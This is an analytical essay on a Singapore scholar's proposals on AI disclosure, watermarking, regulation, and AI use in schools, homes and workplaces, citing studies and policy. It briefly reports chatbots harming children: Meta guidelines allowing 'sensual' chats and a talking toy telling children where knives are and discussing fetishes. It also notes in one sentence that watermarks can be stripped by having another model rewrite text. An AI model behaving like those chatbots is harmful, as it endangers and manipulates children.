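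The five-page commentary covers a single programme, so it cannot show that dialogue would have worked better. The adoption figures don't settle the matter either. Huang, Tay and colleagues, in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, put uptake above 70 per cent by December 2020, but the government was by then making the system compulsory. *The TraceTogether Matrix Has You* instead attributes the high uptake to Singaporeans' willing acceptance of surveillance, which they had come to see as reasonable. Still, real dialogue with the public would probably have raised the question of police access before officials made a promise they could not keep. Once officials had broken it, people needed a legal limit on police access more than better communication.

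Lim saw a similar failure of trust in the SimplyGo protest. The new system did not show the fare and remaining balance at the gate. In January 2024, after two weeks of complaints, the government dropped the change and set aside S$40 million to keep the old fare cards working. Lim told Roy Choudhury that the sums involved in each journey were small, but that commuters' feeling of trust was "priceless". The missing display supports her interpretation, because passengers could no longer check each charge at the gate. A simpler explanation is that they disliked losing a useful feature, whether or not they trusted the authority. Lim's dream project, a laboratory where officials, engineers and citizens design public services together, might have revealed the problem in either case.

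### Should AI have to identify itself?

Lim continued to alternate between requests to companies and demands on them. In *Deepening Digital Literacy through Algorithmic Explainers* (December 2022), she asked them to publish plain accounts of how their algorithms work. Her example was Grab, an early funder of the institute that published the piece. A viral TikTok video claimed that Grab charged less when passengers typed in a destination than when they picked a saved one. Grab answered that fares depended on supply and demand, and published an explanation of how it matches passengers with drivers. Lim wanted such "algorithmic explainers" to become standard practice in every organisation. They can clear up a misunderstanding, but passengers cannot check whether Grab's explanation is accurate.

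Two months later, after the launch of ChatGPT, Lim (2023) was much blunter in *Human or bot?*. Websites constantly make people prove they are human, by picking out traffic lights in a grid, while AI hardly ever has to be identified as AI. CNET, a technology news site, had run AI-written articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff", including one on compound interest with at least five significant errors. Medical researchers mistook 32 per cent of ChatGPT's fabricated abstracts for real ones. Lim conceded that under these conditions, telling consumers to sharpen their digital literacy "rings hollow", despite having campaigned for it for years.

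She wanted innovation and regulation to advance labelling and watermarking, "so that AI is forced to reveal its hand". She welcomed a watermark OpenAI had developed, provided the company tested it rigorously and used it at scale. She also thought China's new rules, which banned the removal of watermarks, might be instructive, although she knew readers would find them heavy-handed.

People need help telling bots from humans. In *Human or Not?* (2023), an online game with more than 1.5 million players, those who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognised it only 60 per cent of the time. Newer models are more convincing. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, had participants chat with a human and an AI at the same time and say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a character, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent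 of the time.

At most points in a sentence, a language model could use any of several words, and watermarking software makes it favour some of them according to a secret key. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can check whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance. The method needs a fairly long text with many free word choices, so it works poorly on short or factual answers. Users can also remove the watermark by having another model rewrite the text, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave it out. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini models in 2024. In August that year, OpenAI said it had still not released its own watermark because people could get round it and because it might stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI to help them write. Self-regulation failed to meet Lim's condition that watermarks be used at scale.

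Visible labels have problems too. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on large platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled about 30 per cent. Labels that do appear may also have little effect on readers. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford (2025) showed some 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy and told some of them that an AI was the author. Nearly all of that group believed the label, but the arguments persuaded them as much as they did the other participants. In other experiments, AI labels made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones.

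So labels are a weak defence against misinformation. Readers can learn from them who produced a text, the first of the four questions Lim wanted readers to ask in 2018, but not whether it is true. Disclosing the use of AI in the byline would not have corrected CNET's arithmetic. The case for disclosure is stronger where people have a direct interest in knowing whom they are dealing with, as with a bank's chatbot or a news site, and where a regulator can find the company responsible.

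Lim continues to press for ethical AI in her later writing but adds little detail about enforcement. In the abstract of *Ethical AI*, her book's chapter on AI, Lim (2025) writes that "lofty ideals and hard realities often part ways" and cites prejudiced chatbots, unfair algorithms and deepfakes.

### Singapore's rules in late 2026

Singapore has kept to its voluntary approach. In 2023, when an MP asked about setting up a body to regulate AI, MCI replied that the technology had too many uses for a "one-size-fits-all approach" and that nobody could anticipate every risk. It pointed to its guidelines and to AI Verify, a free toolkit for testing AI systems. The government has since published two more voluntary frameworks, one for generative AI in 2024, which recommends watermarks and similar methods, and one for AI agents in January 2026.

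The latest measures also rely on training and cooperation. According to *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), a Petir article on the ruling party's website, the government will help 10,000 enterprises become fluent in AI and give more than 150,000 public officers digital, data and design skills. Singapore had no general AI law then and appears to have none now.

| What Lim asked for | Where Singapore stands |
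|---|---|
| Ethics in the training of people who build technology | Partly met; universities teach it, but engineers have no general duty to study it |
| A national ethics council | Met in 2018, with power only to advise |
| Rules for sensors in public places | Partly met; officials who misuse the data commit a crime, but the main privacy law exempts public agencies |
| AI ethics "beyond guidelines" | Met only for particular harms, such as election deepfakes |
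| Compulsory data sharing by technology companies | Not met |
| Explanations of algorithms | Encouraged, but largely left to companies |
| Disclosure of AI-made text | Recommended, but not generally required |

The government is right that a single rulebook would fit badly, and it can revise guidelines faster than laws. But it can also write narrow duties into law quickly when it wants to, as it did for TraceTogether data and election deepfakes. A duty to tell customers when they are talking to a machine would be narrower than either.

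## When to use AI and when not to: schools, homes and workplaces

On 21 August 2025, a few days after Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's National Day Rally speech, The Straits Times published Lim's essay *How not to use AI is a skill Singapore must master*. Lim accepts that AI is here to stay and that the economy needs it, but argues that people must also learn when not to use it. She describes what this requires at each stage of life from preschool to mid-career. She worries that people who let AI do their thinking may lose skills or never acquire them, and that poorer families may fall further behind. Protecting skills requires less use of AI, while helping poorer families often requires more, so the advice has to vary with age and task.

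### Young children and talking toys

Lim begins with small children growing up among phones and tablets. Her evidence comes from a study with Jean Yeung, a sociologist then at the National University of Singapore, which the two described in *Mind the gap* (2021), a Straits Times op-ed. In 2018 and 2019 the researchers collected data, including time diaries, on a nationally representative sample of 5,017 children aged six and under. The table compares children in state rental flats for low-income households with those in private housing.

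| | Rental flats | Private housing |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly time on computers, tablets and phones, up to age six | 4 h 28 min | 1 h 12 min |
| Daily use of devices for games, ages three to six | 27% | 7.1% |
| Daily use of devices for learning, ages three to six | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| Parents who read to their children every day | 14% | Half |
| Children with 50 books or more | One in ten | Over half |

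The gap is wide, but four and a half hours a week is less than 40 minutes a day, within the one-hour limit the health ministry recommends for most of this age group. Children in rental flats also used devices for learning about twice as often as the others. They were worse off mainly in what else they had at home and how often an adult joined in. The op-ed gives figures on supervision by the mother's education rather than by income. Among children aged three to six whose mothers had at most secondary education, 34.2 per cent used phones and tablets on their own, compared with 19.5 per cent of children whose mothers were graduates.

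Children who spent longer on devices scored lower in early maths and word recognition, especially if they spent at least half of that time without a parent. The devices may not have lowered the scores, because many of these children also had fewer books and read less with their parents. A later Singapore study, summarised in SingTeach's *Screen Time and Preschoolers* (2025), again found that high screen use was more common in poorer and less educated households.

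Yeung and Lim collected their data before chatbots reached young children. Lim now worries about apps and toys that converse with children. She cites a Reuters report that Meta's internal guidelines let its chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children, a passage that Meta removed after Reuters asked about it. In a talk to teachers in Jakarta, which SMU reported, she said that a chatbot in a toy can use what a child says to manipulate the child.

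She soon had a better example from a test of such toys. In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, found that a teddy bear called Kumma would tell children where to find knives and would discuss sexual fetishes. Parents could not have learned this from the box. The bear's maker, Singapore-based FoloToy, suspended sales for a time.

Lim's essay nevertheless relies mainly on parents. She wants preschools to teach them how to choose toys and set controls, with technology companies helping to pay. But in a survey by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, only 37 per cent of parents felt confident about guiding their child's digital habits, and those who were less confident named lack of time as a main reason. Workshops would not give these parents more time, but makers of talking toys could test their products before sale, which would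 protect children whose parents never attend a workshop.

Lim moved in this direction two months later in a CNA commentary written with Chew. They asked for child-friendly defaults and risk audits, and wanted Singapore to hold platforms accountable for risky designs. They opposed bans on phones and social media because, they said, children get around them and are unprepared when they end. They preferred to add features gradually, as an Oxford psychologist did when he gave his children phones from the age of three, at first with only family photographs on them.

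### Learning at school

Lim welcomes AI in schools because teachers can supervise how pupils use it. But primary pupils are still forming their learning habits, and she wants teachers to show them "when and why not to" use AI as well as when to use it. Difficult concepts take effort to master. A pupil who summarises a chapter has to decide what matters in it and notices what is still unclear. If AI writes the summary, the pupil hands in a better one without doing that thinking.

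Lim had made a similar argument about AI search in a 2023 essay, warning that ready-made answers could cause critical thinking to atrophy and that advertising could influence the answers users get. The point about advertising has held up, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Lim advised readers to check AI answers against other sources, which is the critical literacy she has long campaigned for. Checking is hardest for beginners, who know too little to spot a doubtful answer.

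The best evidence for her view of learning comes from a Turkish high school. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes totalling nearly a thousand pupils to practise maths in one of three ways, as they report in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). One group had only books and notes, another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answers. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48 per cent higher than the book group, and the tutor group 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the book group, while the tutor group did about as well as the book group.

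The experiment supports Lim's claim that handing a task to AI harms learning, and the pupils did not notice the harm. It also suggests that a well-designed tool can prevent it, though the tutor's large benefit during practice did not carry over to the exam.

Other designs may do better. Google tested an AI-augmented textbook that adapts a text to the reader, and Times Higher Education reports 11 per cent higher retention in randomised trials. The study had only 60 teenagers, who read about a single topic, and Google was testing its own product. Evidence from surveys is weaker. IPS Commons, the journal of a Singapore policy institute, cites Michael Gerlich's finding that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more often.

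Singapore has little evidence of its own on how AI affects student learning. In February 2026 the education minister, Desmond Lee, told Parliament that the ministry had no local data and was studying the question, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore studies AI's impact on student learning*.

The ministry's policy is nonetheless close to what Lim asked for. Mothership's *Students who rely on AI instead of learning deeply* (2026) reported that Lee said in May that schools would teach students when they should not use AI. Pupils start using AI in Primary 4, at about age ten, under a teacher's supervision and only with tools designed for education. The Ministry of Education explains that by then they can read, count and, to some extent, plan and evaluate their own work. Secondary students gradually work with AI on their own, through tasks meant to guard against what the ministry calls "cognitive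 outsourcing". Nothing shows that the ministry took the idea from Lim, and many teachers were already concerned about shortcuts.

Homework is harder to control. Desmond Lee acknowledged the risks outside school, and The Online Citizen's *Desmond Lee says AI use in schools balanced, age-appropriate with safeguards* (2026) reports that he hopes students will internalise good habits. Habits may not be enough, as the Turkish pupils show, because a student who feels that the chatbot is helping has no reason to stop.

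Teachers therefore have to recognise harmful use, and Lim wants more support for them. She praises a government fellowship that trains teachers in AI, and wants teachers to have time to share their experiments. She also recommends a ChatGPT course for educators that her own university's training arm sells. The ministry trains teachers to use AI "only when it benefits learning", in the words of Lee Lin Yee (2026), its head of educational technology. Telling productive use from a shortcut is the most difficult part of the job, and Kenneth Tiong, an opposition MP, asked the ministry how teachers would learn to do it.

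### University and the first job

For university students, Lim worries more about unequal access to AI than about overuse. Companies charge for their best models, so students who can pay may produce better projects. She also cites Toby Stuart, an American academic, who expects employers to rely on connections and pedigree once AI makes every application letter look good. Lim therefore wants to equalise access to internships as well as to AI.

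Internships may matter more to students than access to the best model, because a good free chatbot can narrow the gap in written work but cannot provide contact with employers. Entry-level work is also getting harder to find. The share of new graduates from Singapore's universities in full-time permanent jobs fell from 79.4 per cent in 2024 to 74.4 per cent in 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore must train more people to build AI, top official says* (2026).

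The government has done more about the software. It has promised six months of premium AI tools to people who take selected AI courses, and citizens aged 18 and above are eligible (Singapore Budget's *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*), but six months is short compared with a degree. In April 2026, Desmond Lee announced a committee to guide the use of AI across higher education (Tabla's *New Committee to Lead Systemic AI Integration in Schools* (2026)) and said that graduates would get rebates on AI modules from late 2026 (Pillai, 2026). The government had already opened as many as 800 paid traineeships for recent graduates in October 2025. The traineeships add places but do not ensure that students without connections get them.

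### Keeping skills at work

Lim's main evidence on adults is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which she had already discussed in a December essay (Lim, 2024). She writes that Singaporeans' literacy starts to decline "as early as at 27 to 34 years old" and concludes that retraining should start sooner.

The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* largely supports the claim. Singapore is one of six countries where literacy fell even in the youngest group that the OECD could follow. This group was aged 27 to 34 at the second test, in 2022–23, and about eight years younger at the first, so the decline may have begun in their early twenties. The OECD compared separate samples of people born in the same years rather than retesting the same people.

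Lim attributes the decline to disuse, since jobs exercise a narrower range of skills than school does. But the OECD found no such fall in this group's numeracy, and numeracy among Singapore's adults overall rose by 17 points. If disuse were the cause, it would have to weaken reading but not arithmetic. Language may be part of the explanation. NTU's *Literacy Skills in Singapore adults decline as early as the late 20s* (2024) points out that Singapore ran the survey in English, and some people probably use less English after they leave school. IAL's *Skills Proficiency In Singapore* (2025), from the national institute for adult learning, puts the steep decline at 35 and later. Lim's advice to start early is still reasonable, but a worker whose reading is getting worse needs to practise reading, which a course on AI tools may not provide.

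Lim also helped to review research on how workplaces adapt to technology. Trenerry, Chng and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing Workplaces for Digital Transformation*, first chose the factors they thought important and then looked for studies of each. They searched one large database for work in English from 2000 to August 2020, followed up references, and kept empirical studies from journals above a certain citation score. They grouped the factors into three levels:

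- **Individual:** adoption of technology, attitudes to change, skills and training, resilience and adaptability, and well-being
- **Group:** communication and collaboration, workplace relationships and team identity, and team resilience
- **Organisation:** leadership, human resources, and culture

The review was not systematic, as its authors acknowledge, and they chose the factors beforehand, so it works better as a checklist than as a test of which factors matter most. Its findings on training are still useful. Employees apply more of what they learn when they volunteer for a course and help design it, and they turn against technology that they expect will eliminate their jobs. But the review mostly treats adoption as the goal, so it offers little help to a manager deciding whether a task should stay with people.

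In a January 2025 essay about what she had learned from her washing machine, Lim (2025) argued that automation should complement human skills and not seek to displace them. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, gave Parliament an example in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*. Geraldine Lau, an auditor with 27 years at KPMG, built an AI agent that gathers information from company announcements, and she uses the time it saves to assess risks. Lau knows where the agent should look because she spent years reading such documents. A new auditor who starts with the agent may never gain that knowledge.

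An experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2026, suggests that this danger is real. They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things generally scored higher on the quiz than those who had it write the code. The study was small and measured learning on a single day, but it extends the Turkish result to adults.

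### What AI could not do in 2022

People can complement AI only in tasks where they still add something, and there are now fewer of those. In *What AI still can't do* (2022), published three months before ChatGPT was released, Lim wrote that AI programs could not reason, make sense of several sources or reconcile opposing views. She cited the scientist Gary Marcus, who argued that machine learning on ever larger data sets would never produce general intelligence. Her main example was Meta's BlenderBot, which had called Mark Zuckerberg "creepy".

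AI has since overtaken most of this. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A month earlier, Microsoft reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that its system, which asks questions, orders tests and weighs the results, correctly diagnosed 85.5 per cent of a set of difficult published cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed about 20 per cent, but they worked without the colleagues and reference materials they would have in a hospital.

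Lim's 2025 argument about schools is stronger than the one in her 2022 essay because it does not depend on what AI gets wrong. A pupil who has AI write an essay misses the practice, however good the result is. Employers, by contrast, pay for the result, so they have less reason to keep people on a task as AI improves. If Lim wants machines to complement workers, someone has to pay for the training that employers no longer find worthwhile.

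### Learning to build with AI

Leslie Teo, a senior director at the national research programme AI Singapore, wants the government to treat early-career training as a public good because firms are ceasing to train beginners. In an interview carried by The Star, Teo remarked that junior employees are cheap but AI is cheaper. Teo worries that Singapore is producing certified users of AI when it also needs people who can build it, and that official courses may be years out of date by the time the authorities approve them. In the title of an essay for The Business Times, Teo wrote that knowing how to use AI "is no longer enough", and the caption describes building as "the way capability is formed".

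Leslie Teo and Lim are mostly talking about different people. The same person can learn to write without AI at ten and build software with it at 25. Both want more help for people starting their careers. Their views conflict on beginners who build with AI before they understand what they are building. Teo's emphasis suggests starting early and learning along the way, while Lim's suggests doing the basic parts by hand first. The Anthropic experiment supports Lim's approach if the beginner lets AI write the code, but gives some support to Teo's if the beginner keeps asking AI to explain. Their priorities would also compete for time in a crowded curriculum, because Lim wants more room for cross-cultural literacy, critical thinking and collaboration.

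Singapore's programmes for workers mainly encourage them to use AI. Josephine Teo said that about seven in ten workers already used AI in some way, and promised to help 100,000 become "bilingual" in AI and their own profession. The National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), whose research network includes Lim, will pay up to half the cost of members' subscriptions to selected AI tools in a two-year pilot (Mothership's *NTUC to offer up to 50% subscription subsidy for selected AI tools*, 2026). Singapore's Ministry of Manpower plans to judge the free premium subscriptions by measures such as take-up, patterns of use and whether people keep using the tools. A worker who tries AI and sensibly decides to do a task without it would count against the scheme on those measures.

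### Older people and universal access

Lim's August essay does not cover people past working age, but in May 2025 she argued that designers should consider the needs of the elderly and that caregivers need support when they help ageing parents with technology. In her book, she argues more broadly that technology often reproduces inequalities of class, age, gender and ethnicity (Lim, 2025, *Making Technology Work for Everyone*). Many older people cannot avoid systems they find hard to use. For example, a pensioner can choose not to use a bank's chatbot only if the bank still has staff to answer the phone.

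Lim's most practical proposal on this subject came from research during the pandemic. Some low-income students lacked devices or connections for online lessons, and older people and migrants with little English struggled with basic phone functions (NUS's *Making universal digital access universal*, 2023). Ng, Lim and Pang (2022) treat devices, an internet connection and digital literacy as basic needs, and recommend providing all three automatically and affordably, with money from government, community groups and companies. They also want the state to introduce new technology to the people most likely to struggle with it before introducing it across the country.

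That order would be slower and cost more at the start, but it would reveal problems while designers could still fix them. Singapore's AI programmes for adults mostly use the opposite order. The free subscriptions go to people who have already completed a course, and the "bilingual" scheme begins with accountants and lawyers, whom the government chose because AI heavily affects their work.
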